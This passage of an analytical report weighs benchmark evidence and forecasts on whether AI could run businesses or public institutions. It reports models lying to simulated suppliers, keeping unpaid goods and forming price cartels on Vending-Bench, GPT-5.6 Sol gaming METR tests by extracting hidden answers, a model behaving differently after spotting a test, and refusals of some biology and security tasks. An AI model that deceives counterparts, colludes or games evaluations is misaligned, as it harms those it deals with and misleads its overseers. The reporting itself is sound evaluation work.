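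- **Language:** Some models recommend a nuclear strike far less often when they reason in Japanese instead of English, a result that Jensen and colleagues cite from *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026).

The fixed list of options also affects the results. When the researchers added "None of the above" to a sample of questions, models chose it in 12 of 64 answers about escalation and 14 of 24 about arms control. All 14 of those arms control answers proposed cooperating on certain conditions. Diplomats spend much of their time on such conditions, so a test that offers only "cooperate" and "do not cooperate" can make a model look less cooperative than it is.

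### Judging advice without a right answer

Researchers can count how often a model recommends a nuclear threat, but they can't determine whether the recommendation is right. No state has used nuclear weapons in war since 1945, so there is no record of which decisions in a modern crisis lead to their use. Payne adds that the long period without nuclear war may be partly due to luck. A model that always chose restraint would do well on most people's idea of a safety test, but an opponent who knew this could exploit the model, as GPT-5.2's opponents did in the games without a deadline.

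Expert answers would at least provide a comparison, but Jensen and colleagues didn't collect any, partly because experts disagree so much that a useful baseline would need many of them. Such a baseline could show whether people also contradict themselves when they see the same crisis twice, which would help readers interpret the 43% figure. But matching the experts wouldn't prove a model's answers right, since experts can all be wrong.

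Real opponents can also do things that a simulation's designers did not think of. In 1962, President Kennedy helped to end the Cuban missile crisis by secretly promising to withdraw American missiles from Turkey. Jensen and colleagues' five options for a crisis do not allow a private offer of this kind. A model might well have suggested one if allowed to, and an open-ended test could check this. The test could not use the Cuban crisis, though, because every large model's training data includes accounts of how it ended.

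## What has improved from one generation of models to the next

To find out whether scaling removes failures, researchers have to give old and new models the same task. Crisis games with different rules don't meet this condition, and neither do shops whose tools and customers changed along with the model. A few series of tests do, or come close.

### A year with a vending machine

The longest series of tests on running a business comes from Andon Labs, the company behind the boutique and the café. In *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), models managed a simulated vending machine. Each task was very simple, but the agents often performed worse as the run went on.

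Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* describes the current version. A model starts with $500 and runs one vending machine in San Francisco for a simulated year. It looks for suppliers online, orders by email, moves goods from a storeroom to the machine and sets prices. Suppliers may overcharge, deliver late or go out of business. Sales depend on the weather, the season and the day of the week as well as on price. The machine costs $2 a day, and the run ends early if the model fails to pay for more than ten days in a row. The score is the money in the account at the end, averaged over several runs.

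| Best model so far | Date | Average final balance |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | just under $5,500 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | $8,018 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | spring 2026 | $10,937 |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | $11,182 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | $15,515 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | November 2026 | $16,484 |

The first figure comes from Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits*, and the last from *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), by the Chinese technology outlet 新智元. The best score on the same task tripled in a year. The simulation gave the newer models no more information about the market than the older ones, so missing context can't be the main reason the older ones earned less. This is fairly good evidence that scaling makes models better at managing a small, simple business.

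Progress was less steady than the table suggests, because a list of records can only go up. In Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), Grok rose from $35 with version 4.3 to $10,537 with version 4.7, and GPT-6 Sol made one and a half times as much as GPT-5.6 Sol. But Claude Opus 5.5 made $9,235, about $1,900 less than Opus 5. Andon Labs gives margins of roughly $1,000 to $2,000 around the leading scores, so Gemini 4 Carbon's lead over Astra may be due to chance.

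All the models earn far less than the simulation allows. Andon Labs calculates that a good strategy could make about $206 a day for 302 days, or roughly $63,000. The best model earns about a quarter of that. Epoch AI's short guide to the test, *Vending-Bench 2*, describes the $63,000 as what a strong human strategy could reach, but the figure comes from a calculation, not from people playing. In September, Andon Labs fitted a line through the record scores that rises by $822 a month. At that rate, the record would take more than four and a half years to reach $63,000.

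### Suppliers who believe a false quote

The CEO-Bench developers object that Vending-Bench's simulated suppliers can reward unrealistic promises, and Andon Labs' records contain a similar case. On day 6 of one run, Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 for a can of soda. After its supplier refused its request for a lower price, the model told a competing supplier that it currently paid $1.00, and the competitor matched the invented price.

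A real wholesaler might also believe such a lie, but it could ask to see an invoice, and a buyer who lied often would become known for it. Part of a high score may therefore come from lying to a gullible counterpart, which a housing department would not want its buyer to do when purchasing boilers.

Profits mostly rose from one generation to the next, while honesty improved in some respects and got worse in others. GPT-6 Astra achieved a high score without lying, according to Andon Labs, which counts a false statement as a lie only if the model had the true figure in front of it or made the number up on purpose. GPT-6 Sol, released three weeks later, was the first GPT model that Andon Labs caught lying to suppliers, and it also kept goods it had not paid for. In a version of the test where several models compete at one location, Opus 5 proposed or joined price cartels in all six of its games.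 Opus 5.5 considered collusion about thirty times and rejected it each time.

Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 also refused to give customers refunds, whereas in Anthropic's office Claudius and its AI boss gave money away. The instructions may explain the difference, because under the Vending-Bench prompt only the final bank balance counts, and refunds lower it.

### How long a task models can finish

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, covers a much wider range of tasks, though mostly in software. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how it measures the time horizon. METR pays skilled people to do more than a hundred tasks and records how long they take. It then lets a model try each task several times and fits a curve to the results, which we can write as

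p = 1/(1 + (t/h)^b),

where p is the model's chance of success, t is the time a person needs, h is the 50% horizon and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) gave OpenAI's o3 a 50% horizon of about 110 minutes in spring 2025. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February 2026, according to *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026). METR replaced part of its task set between the two measurements, but its *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that the new estimates for older models mostly fell within the old margins of error. So the increase is real, at least for this kind of task.

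The horizon shrinks quickly when the required success rate rises above 50%. If a model has a 50% horizon of 16 hours and an 80% horizon of four hours, which corresponds to b = 1, the same curve gives a 99% horizon of just under ten minutes. The ten-minute figure only illustrates the shape of the curve. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, because it would need many more very short tasks and a few faulty ones would spoil the result. It expects horizons at high reliability to grow at a similar pace to the 50% horizon, since the 50% and 80% trends have been very similar.

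The task set has also become too easy. METR warned in May 2026 that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable because it had too few tasks that long. METR (2026) also found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated by exploiting bugs in the tests more often than any other public model it had evaluated with the same harness. In one task, the model extracted hidden code that contained the expected answer. The model's time horizon depended heavily on how METR treated such attempts, so METR couldn't give a simple figure for it.

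### Messier work

Unlike most institutional work, METR's tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and automatic scoring. In the original study, METR rated its longer tasks on 16 features that make work "messy", such as a changing environment or the risk of irreversible mistakes. Models did worse on the messier tasks, but improved at a similar pace on both the messier and the less messy ones. That supports the scaling argument, although none of the tasks was as messy as running a department for a year.

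Automatic scoring also overstates the models' ability. In a METR study of code changes that had passed a benchmark's tests, the software's maintainers would have rejected about half, for reasons such as poor quality or ignoring the project's conventions. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) found similar growth in other fields, such as self-driving and computer use, but from very different starting levels.

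*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) presents METR's latest results, on longer and more open-ended tasks. In one task, models designed a new test of AI models, and METR's researchers judged the designs. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review, the staff found none of the designs useful, yet newer models such as Opus 5.5 reached "borderline above the bar" on this work, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. These two claims are hard to reconcile, unless a design can be competent without being worth using. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

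Some AI companies have begun to publish how well their agents do on real work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that between March and October 2026, agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Agents succeeded in 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but only 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that serve models to users. OpenAI is assessing its own product, and its researchers may have given the agents harder tasks as they came to trust them.

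Such data look much less impressive at a higher standard. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam calculates that models succeed 80% of the time on real tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Naam adjusted OpenAI's figure upwards to account for ambiguous assignments and broken tools. Extrapolations of METR's chart to current models give task lengths 41 and 33 times as long, respectively.

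Part of this gap arises because METR times newcomers to a task, and an insider might do the same job up to ten times faster. Dividing the extrapolations by ten still leaves them three to four times too high. A housing department should therefore not expect an agent with a horizon of "a working day" to do a day of its caseworkers' work.

### Documents, projects and professional jobs

GDPval, a test OpenAI introduced in 2025, covers 44 occupations, including social workers and administrative managers. Professionals compare a document by a model with one by an experienced colleague, without knowing which is which. They rated the best model's document at least as good in about 48% of cases in September 2025, and OpenAI reported 83% for GPT-5.4 in March 2026. But the test covers only documents that people in these occupations might write. Someone has already decided that the document is necessary,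 collected the background files and written the instructions, and nobody acts on the result.

The Remote Labor Index, by Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety, tests AI agents on whole freelance projects, such as an architectural plan or a small video game. At its launch in October 2025, the best agent completed only 2.5% of them to a standard that a reasonable client would accept. Newer agents have very probably done better. But even completing every project wouldn't show that an agent could manage, because each project comes from a client who already knows what they want. A manager has to decide which projects to pay for and notice when one no longer makes sense.

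In November 2026, *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) tested agents on harder professional work. (This Patel is Dylan Patel of the research firm SemiAnalysis.) Agents have up to eight hours and, in the finance tasks, must find what they need among thousands of files. Tamindir's *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi* reports that Opus 5.5 came first with 12% and that every model scored zero on law. Safety filters lowered some scores because models refused certain tasks in biology and computer security. The designers left out government because they expect the first large AI revenues elsewhere. There are no earlier results for comparison yet, but GDPx shows that a model can write a professional's documents well and still be far from doing the professional's job.

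### Twenty steps in a row

Long tasks require far more reliability than short ones because errors accumulate. If errors are independent and nobody corrects them, a 20-step task succeeds 36% of the time when each step has a 95% chance of success, and 82% of the time when each step has a 99% chance.

The same calculation explains how a small improvement in accuracy can greatly lengthen the time horizon. If a model gets each step right 95% of the time, its chance of finishing without an error drops to one half after about 13 steps. At 99%, it drops to one half after about 69 steps, so a model that makes a fifth as many errors can do jobs about five times as long.

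Checking changes the result a great deal. Suppose that after each step a check catches a share c of the errors, that the agent then tries once more with the same chance of success, and that the check never rejects correct work. The success rate per step becomes

p + (1 − p) × c × p.

| Success per step | No check | Check catches half | Check catches 80% | Check catches all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
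| 95% | 36% | 59% | 79% | 95% |
| 99% | 82% | 90% | 96% | 99.8% |

The weaker model with a check that catches 80% of errors does almost as well as the stronger model without one. An agency could therefore get much of the benefit of the next generation of models by adding good checks, if its work allows them. It can check each step of a rent-support calculation, but not of a two-year housing plan.

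The weakest assumption here is that errors are independent. METR gave GPT-5 repeated attempts at tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours. It succeeded every time at about a third of them, failed every time at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Retrying doesn't help with tasks the model always fails. An average success rate of 95% per step could mean that 19 of a job's 20 steps always work and one never does, so no job is ever finished. It could also mean that the agent misunderstands one job in twenty from the start and does the others perfectly, so 95% of jobs succeed. An agency needs to know which pattern its agent's errors follow before it relies on retries.

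### What the gains came from

A score can improve because of a better model, a better harness, better procedures, or training on tasks that resemble the test. Vending-Bench isolates the effect of the model fairly well, because every model gets the same kind of tools. The effect of the harness can be just as large. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the test's standard harness and 99.9% with one that used special software for OpenAI's model, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. In CEO-Bench, by contrast, two strong models earned less in their makers' own harnesses. In Project Vend, compulsory price checks were among the most useful changes, and they would have helped an older model too.

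Training for the test is the hardest cause to rule out. Reinforcement learning has driven much of the progress in coding and mathematics, where a program can mark the answers. The LessWrong post *METR time horizons now 10x year* links reinforcement learning to the faster growth of METR's time horizons, which grew about threefold a year before 2024 and later about tenfold a year. If the gains come mainly from practice on automatically marked tasks, they may carry over poorly to the work of a ministry. GDPx has a related problem, because the companies that wrote its tasks sell training data to AI developers.

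Researchers could separate the causes by running an old and a new model in both an old and a new harness, with the same written procedures, and then repeating all four combinations on a task no developer has seen. Hardly anyone does this, partly because it is expensive. One simulated year on Vending-Bench costs $810 in fees with Astra, though only $104 with GPT-6 Sol.

### Old failures and new ones

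Models have improved most at working consistently over long runs, which Vending-Bench was built to test. The original agents tended to break down partway through. The best current models keep using their tools at a steady rate until the end of the simulated year, according to Andon Labs, and they are good at finding low prices. Newer models also seem less naive than GPT-5.1, from late 2025, which once paid a supplier before it had a confirmed order and then found that the supplier had gone out of business. GPT-5.1 also bought soda cans for $2.40 each.

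Some newer models have the opposite trouble. Claude Fable 5.2 identified the exercise as a test and recalled details of the Vending-Bench paper. When a supplier closed or a customer complained, it treated these events as possible traps. 新智元 reports that it placed only small orders, missed the wholesale discounts and paid about 40% more than others for the same goods. It finished twelfth with $9,628. Andon Labs thinks caution only partly explains the result, because the model also had trouble keeping track of things. An agent that treats its situation as a test might behave quite differently in a real office, for better or worse.

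Memory, rule-following and commercial judgement are still weak. Models broke at least one rule of the task in 196 of 200 computer-security trials in GDPx. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, agents think up and run their own web businesses with real money. The 15 businesses listed had made 12 sales in total and lost about $2,700, and none was profitable. They lacked customers, and steady work on a badly chosen product would not have helped. The count looks early, though, and many human start-ups sell nothing in their first weeks. Final balances also can't show which decisions were to blame, a weakness that *AutoVend* (2026) points out in such tests generally.

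### Faster coding, few more releases

Large gains on individual tasks may change an organisation very little. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180%, while releases of finished software rose by only 30%. Some of the extra coding may have gone into better or larger releases, which a count of releases would not measure.

Amdahl's law provides a simpler explanation. If activity measures speed, coding became 2.8 times as fast and the whole process 1.3 times as fast. Both figures are consistent with coding originally being about 36% of the work behind a release, since 0.64 + 0.36/2.8 is about 0.77, or 1/1.3. Deciding what to build, reviewing, testing and getting approval would make up the rest. Even instant coding would then increase the number of releases by only 56%.

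Optimists reply that firms need time to reorganise. The economic historian Paul David made the best-known case for this in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). Edison opened his first power stations in the early 1880s, but in 1900 electric motors still provided less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories. A steam-powered factory had one big engine that turned long shafts, which drove every machine through belts. At first, many owners just replaced the steam engine with a big electric motor and kept the shafts. The large gains came when each machine had its own motor, because owners could then build on one floor and arrange the machines in the order of the work. Manufacturing productivity took off only in the 1920s.

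Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2021), in *The Productivity J-Curve*, add that official statistics can at first make a new technology look worse than it is. Firms spend on new procedures and training before they see the benefits, and the statistics largely fail to count this spending as investment.

The reply is plausible, and software firms can change a review process much faster than a manufacturer can rebuild a factory. But people could use it to explain away any disappointing result for forty years, and electricity is an example chosen because it succeeded. The reply would be more convincing if firms that had redesigned their reviews and approvals around AI released much more software than similar firms that had only bought the tools. Managers would have done that redesigning, so for now such a result would be evidence of what people can do with AI in their organisations, and much weaker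 evidence that AI could reorganise one itself.

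## Forecasts and why they differ

Few forecasters have tried to predict when AI could run or reorganise an institution. Most predict when AI will write software without human programmers, or when general AI will exist, usually meaning a system that does nearly all mental work at least as well as people. A few questions on public forecasting sites come closer to an AI in charge of a company or a public office, but hardly anyone has answered them.

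### Chief executives and senators

The closest match is on Metaculus, a site that combines volunteers' forecasts. In *When will the first company with a market cap above the given* (will_aldred, 2024), participants estimate when a company above a certain market value will first be "openly run by an AI CEO". In autumn 2025, the combined forecast of 18 people was August 2050 for a company worth more than $1 billion and June 2065 for one worth more than $1 trillion. Participants could expect this gap even if they thought larger companies were no harder to run. Thousands of companies are worth more than $1 billion and very few are worth $1 trillion, so the first AI chief executive is more likely to appear at a smaller one.

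The forecast is also very uncertain. In an earlier copy of the question on Metaculus, the middle 50% of the forecast for one of the two company sizes ran from 2034 to 2091, and forecasters gave a 21% chance that it would not happen by 2100. The word "openly" also matters because it excludes a company whose human chief executive signs whatever an AI proposes.

A company with hardly any staff is a related idea. IMD's *Beware of the billion dollar business with zero employees* reports that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, is confident that a one-person company worth $1 billion will appear soon. The 60 forecasters in Metaculus' *Will a company with 1 employee achieve a $1 billion valuation* (2025) gave this a 6% chance before 2030. Such a company would be legal, since the one employee would still be in charge, so the forecasters must have had other doubts. AI may not be able to do the work, or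 the founder may choose to hire people. The number of employees can also understate how many people work for a company. IMD cites the delivery company DoorDash, which has 23,700 employees and eight million drivers who don't count as employees.

Forecasts of whether an AI will hold public office depend heavily on what counts as holding it. In July 2025, *Will an AI hold a high national office in the United States* stood at 4% on Manifold, a prediction market where people bet mostly with play money. The AI would have to become president, vice-president, a member of Congress or a Supreme Court justice before 2040, with legal recognition and real power to decide. *Will any AI or algorithm be elected as a state official* stood at 28% on Manifold a few months earlier. For this question, an AI can win in any constituency of any UN member state, with at least 10,000 votes by 2040. A human may even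 be the legal candidate, as long as the campaign presents the AI as the real candidate. The second question covers far more elections, and the AI could win without any change in the law. It doesn't require a more capable AI than the first. Both prices are rough, and only six people had traded on the first question.

Manifold's *Before 2030, will there be an AI-caused administrative disempowerment?* would resolve yes if, for example, AI systems legally restricted access to certain housing or jobs for more than 5% of a country's citizens for at least a year. This is close to the work of a housing department, and a fairly simple system could do it if a government gave it the power. The outcome therefore depends much more on what authority governments give AI systems than on how capable those systems are.

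### Dates for general AI

Many more people have taken part in forecasts of general AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey of AI experts, the public and "superforecasters", people with an unusually good record of prediction. To count as general AI in the survey, a system must outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

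The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the median expert expected it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters' median was 2047. People often quote the 2050 date without mentioning that it assumes the panel will agree before 2100. Multiplying the medians gives a rough overall chance of about 20% by 2039 (0.8 × 0.25) and 40% by 2050.

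A housing director's job is mainly non-physical, so this system would have to outperform nearly all housing directors. But it could do that on nine tenths of their tasks and still leave a person to decide whether damp flats or the waiting list should take priority.

The wording of such questions can distort the results. In an earlier survey, the institute asked what share of the panel would later choose each of three scenarios, such as "rapid progress", and treated the answers as probabilities. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* criticised this approach. If every expert is certain that 30% of the panel will choose "rapid progress" and 60% will choose another scenario, they all think "rapid progress" has almost no chance of winning the vote, but the report would have given it a 30% chance. The institute corrected its report, according to comments on the Forecasting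 Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*. The 2026 question avoids this mistake by asking for the probability of a majority, though the answer still depends on what experts will be willing to call general AI.

AI Impacts, a research project that has surveyed AI researchers since 2016, got two very different dates from its 2023 survey. The combined answers gave a 50% chance by 2047 of AI that can do every task, unaided, better and more cheaply than human workers. They gave a 50% chance only by 2116 of what AI Impacts calls the full automation of labour, when machines could do any occupation better and more cheaply than human workers.

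An occupation consists of tasks, so a machine that can do every task should be able to do every job. Slow adoption can't explain the 69-year gap between the forecasts for tasks and occupations, because AI Impacts asked about technical feasibility in both cases. Different researchers answered the two questions, and those asked about occupations had to think about particular jobs first. Picturing a whole job, such as a surgeon's, may have reminded them of parts they would have left off a list of tasks. Many researchers may also have had no settled view. AI Impacts ran another survey in 2024, and its report, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, describes the results in its headline as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought".

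The forecast years also depend on the statistical methods used. Adamczewski (2024) explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that analysts have to fit a curve to each researcher's few answers and then combine the curves, and that both steps involve judgement. For example, if three researchers say 2035, 2040 and 2110, the median is 2040 but the average is about 2062.

The AI Futures Project, a group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, expects much faster progress. One of its main milestones is the "automated coder", which *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines as an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. An automated coder might be unable to run a housing department, but the group argues that it would speed up research on every other ability. *What if automating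 AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) describes the extreme case, in which AI makes years of progress in months or less, and calls the early evidence for it suggestive but uncertain. In November 2026 AI Futures published an update titled "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All".

### Predictions by people who sell AI

Technology executives have made bold statements about AI doing jobs like theirs. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in November 2025 that his role was one of the "easier things" AI could soon take over (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025). In a podcast that month, Altman said he would be ashamed if OpenAI weren't the first big company with an AI chief executive. Fortune reported in May 2026 that Microsoft's head of AI expected AI to automate all white-collar work, which includes executive jobs, within 18 months.

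Marc Benioff of Salesforce said in January 2025 that today's chief executives would be the last to lead all-human workforces (Fortune, 2025). This claim is weaker than it sounds, because a company with one AI agent among thousands of people would satisfy it.

All four companies sell AI, and their value depends partly on how much work investors expect it to take over. That interest is a reason to discount what their leaders say, but not to dismiss it, because they also see models before anyone else does. Emmett Shear, who ran OpenAI for a few days in November 2023, had a narrower view of the role, saying that good chief executives mostly find problems and should spend their time on decisions that require a human (Fortune (2023)). One such decision would be whether to treat damp or the waiting list as this year's problem.

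Experts without products to sell have disagreed just as much. Those in an OECD survey from before ChatGPT ranked top executives 47th out of 48 kinds of job by how easily they could be automated, ahead of only religious workers (Fortune, 2023). A later study by three American universities placed chief executives in the top 12% of more than 800 occupations that generative AI could significantly change or eliminate. AI can change much of a job without replacing the person who does it, so these results conflict less than they seem to.

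AI companies may be the first large institutions to hand over much of their own management. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) separates the work of AI research from reviewing it and from deciding what to do next. Agents already do most of the work and much of the reviewing. Anthropic's automated monitors flag roughly 100,000 records of agents' activity a week, and people read about 50 of them. Decision-making is the least automated, since people still set the direction and approve releases. Pistillo and colleagues report that the companies expect to remove the last human from the process in 2027 or 2028. They work at Apollo Research, which wants governments to require more disclosure, so they have a reason to stress how fast the change is.

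A much smaller advance would be for an agent to start and manage a training run costing more than $1 million without a person approving each step. The Manifold market *Any frontier AI company states AI fully managed >$1M training run* gave a 31% chance that OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind would publicly report this by the end of 2027. Only two people had traded, so the figure means little, but the question will have a clear answer.

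### From a working day to a working year

Another way to get a date is to extend the trend in METR's time horizons. A full-time job takes about 2,000 hours a year. Claude Mythos Preview, a model from spring 2026, had a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours, the most that METR can reliably measure, and an 80% horizon of about 3.1 hours. The number of doublings needed to get from a horizon of h hours to a working year is

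log₂(2,000/h),

or about 7 from 16 hours and 9.3 from 3.1 hours. How long they take depends on the period used to measure the trend. METR's figure was 89 days per doubling since 2024 and 196 days since 2019, and later estimates are about four months. The dates in the table count from April 2026.

| Time per doubling | 2,000 hours at 50% success | 2,000 hours at 80% success |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days | 1.7 years (around the start of 2028) | 2.3 years (summer 2028) |
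| 4 months | 2.3 years (summer 2028) | 3.1 years (spring 2029) |
| 196 days | 3.7 years (around the start of 2030) | 5.0 years (spring 2031) |

METR's tasks are mostly in software and very unlike the work of governing, so none of these dates is a forecast of when AI could run a government. The trend could also slow if developers run short of money, electricity or good training tasks, or speed up if AI takes over more of the research.

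Even if the trend continued, the results would be less reliable than "a year's work" suggests. Under the curve used earlier for a model with a 16-hour horizon, an agent that succeeded at 50% of 2,000-hour tasks would reach 99% only on tasks of about 20 hours, or two and a half working days. An AI would also have authority only if people granted it, however long its horizon.

The typical expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey expected progress to slow down a great deal. When the survey began on 20 April 2026, the longest 80% horizon was 1.5 hours. Reaching eight hours takes 2.4 doublings, which would happen by August 2027 even at the slowest rate in the table. The median forecast for reaching eight hours was 2028 among superforecasters and 2030 among experts.

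### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, doubt that forecasters can learn much about society from such lines. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that AI will transform the economy over decades, as electricity did. Researchers can invent new methods quickly, but developers then have to turn them into useful products, and organisations have to change how they work. The last step is especially slow where mistakes are dangerous. They cite a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases when outside researchers checked it in a hospital. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to remain in control and to spend more of their time specifying what AI should do and supervising it.

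Scott Alexander and other members of AI Futures replied in *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025). They pointed out that doctors, lawyers and officials already use chatbots without waiting for their institutions to set a policy. They also think sufficiently capable AI could handle much of its own adoption, because it could learn a company's procedures as a new employee does.

Japan opened its AI tool Gennai to most of its civil service within a year, much faster than factories adopted electric motors, but many of the officials surveyed hardly used it. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is mainly about the slower changes that come after people are given a tool. Their comparison with electricity is weaker for an AI that could redesign procedures itself, since an electric motor could not rearrange a factory.

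The two groups agreed in a later joint article that a very strong general AI would not be a normal technology if developers built and deployed one soon. Much of their dispute is therefore about whether such a system will arrive in the next few years. Waiting can settle some of it, such as Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting political events. Khoja, in *AI and Its Consequences*, asks almost the same question with a deadline of the end of November 2026.

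### How earlier forecasts turned out

Experts have repeatedly underestimated progress on tests. In the 2026 survey, the median expert expected the longest 80% time horizon to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a measurement of 3.1 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute had already concluded from an earlier survey that the median expert was substantially underestimating progress on benchmarks (*What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*). AI Impacts found that researchers' forecast date for AI that can do every task moved 13 years earlier between its 2022 and 2023 surveys, after a single year of new models.

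People closer to the industry have often made the opposite mistake. In January 2025, Altman wrote that AI agents might join the workforce that year and materially change what companies produce. That October, even the best agent failed nearly all the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index. In March 2025, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. Pistillo and colleagues report that Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's merged code by November 2026. Amodei was right about the direction, but even his company seems to have reached the figure well after his deadline.

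AI Futures has moved its forecasts both later and earlier. Its best-known work, *AI 2027*, is a scenario from April 2025 in which AI automates AI research within about two years. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, by one of the contributors, said at the time that Kokotajlo's median had already moved to 2028 and that others on the team had later dates. It suggested reading the scenario as a fast case, at about the 80th percentile. In December 2025, the group's improved model put the full automation of coding three to five years later than its earlier model had (AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025)). In 2026, Kokotajlo and his colleague Eli Lifland moved their dates earlier (*A visualization of changing AGI timelines*).

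Revising a forecast is reasonable when new evidence arrives, and most public figures never update their predictions. But if a few months of news can move a careful forecast by several years, a ministry shouldn't plan around any one date.

In these cases, forecasters were mostly too cautious about test scores and too confident about how soon agents would change real work. The examples are too few to prove a general rule, but they fit what Demirer, Musolff and Yang found in software firms, where coding sped up far more than releases did. Raising every forecast to correct for past underestimates would probably predict benchmark scores accurately but overestimate how soon agents will change real work.

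### What the disagreement is about

Published forecasts differ mainly over capability, because few forecasters ask about anything else. They disagree most about whether AI that does AI research will greatly speed up its own development. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), disagreement between experts accounted for about half of the total variation in their forecasts. The rest came from each expert's own uncertainty, which would remain even if they all agreed.

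Reliability gets less attention. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026), experienced workers judged AI's performance on more than 6,000 text-based tasks. On tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, AI's success rate rose from roughly 60% in spring 2024 to over 70% by the third quarter of 2025. If the trend continues, models will do most such tasks to a minimally sufficient standard 88% to 97% of the time by 2030. If a housing department used AI to write 10,000 letters a year, between 300 and 1,200 would be unacceptable at those rates. An optimist and a sceptic could both accept this forecast and still disagree about whether the department should send the letters unread.

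People who forecast whether AI will run institutions probably disagree most about authority. For example, two forecasters might disagree about it when they estimate the chance that an AI will openly run a large public agency by 2040.

| | Capable of the work | Reliable enough, if capable | Given the authority, if both | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First forecaster | 80% | 70% | 20% | 11% |
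| Second forecaster | 60% | 60% | 2% | 0.7% |

Their final estimates differ by a factor of about 16. Their disagreement about authority alone accounts for a factor of ten, although they would sound fairly close in a debate about technology. Real forecasters also seem to care about authority. In Manifold's two questions on public office, the chance was seven times as high when the AI didn't need legal recognition, though part of the difference arises because that question allowed a wider choice of elections. *A Fortune 500 company names an AI model as CEO*, a deliberately far-fetched scenario from the investment bank Saxo, still keeps the AI under the board's control and has a human chief executive of record.

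Authority can also pass to AI without anyone formally granting it. Pistillo and colleagues cite Anthropic's estimate that about 80% of the time in Claude's working sessions is spent waiting for a human. As agents get faster, a company gains more by removing the remaining human steps (Amdahl's law), and it may remove them before the agents are reliable if it fears its rivals. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* expects governments to use advanced AI in the armed forces, intelligence, surveillance and policing, where existing checks on their power are weak. If AI replaces the officials in these fields, nobody will be left to refuse an unlawful order. Slow adoption in housing or welfare is therefore a poor guide to how fast AI will spread in these fields.

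Forecasters could learn more by asking how much authority will be delegated to an AI instead of what title it will hold. For example, they could forecast whether by 2030 any city of more than 500,000 people will let an AI decide who gets public housing, with officials reading fewer than one in a hundred decisions before they take effect. An AI "minister" that issues certificates would not count, nor would a chatbot with a seat on a board. A department where a caseworker signs every draft without reading it would not count either, unless the forecasters also asked how long she spends on each one.
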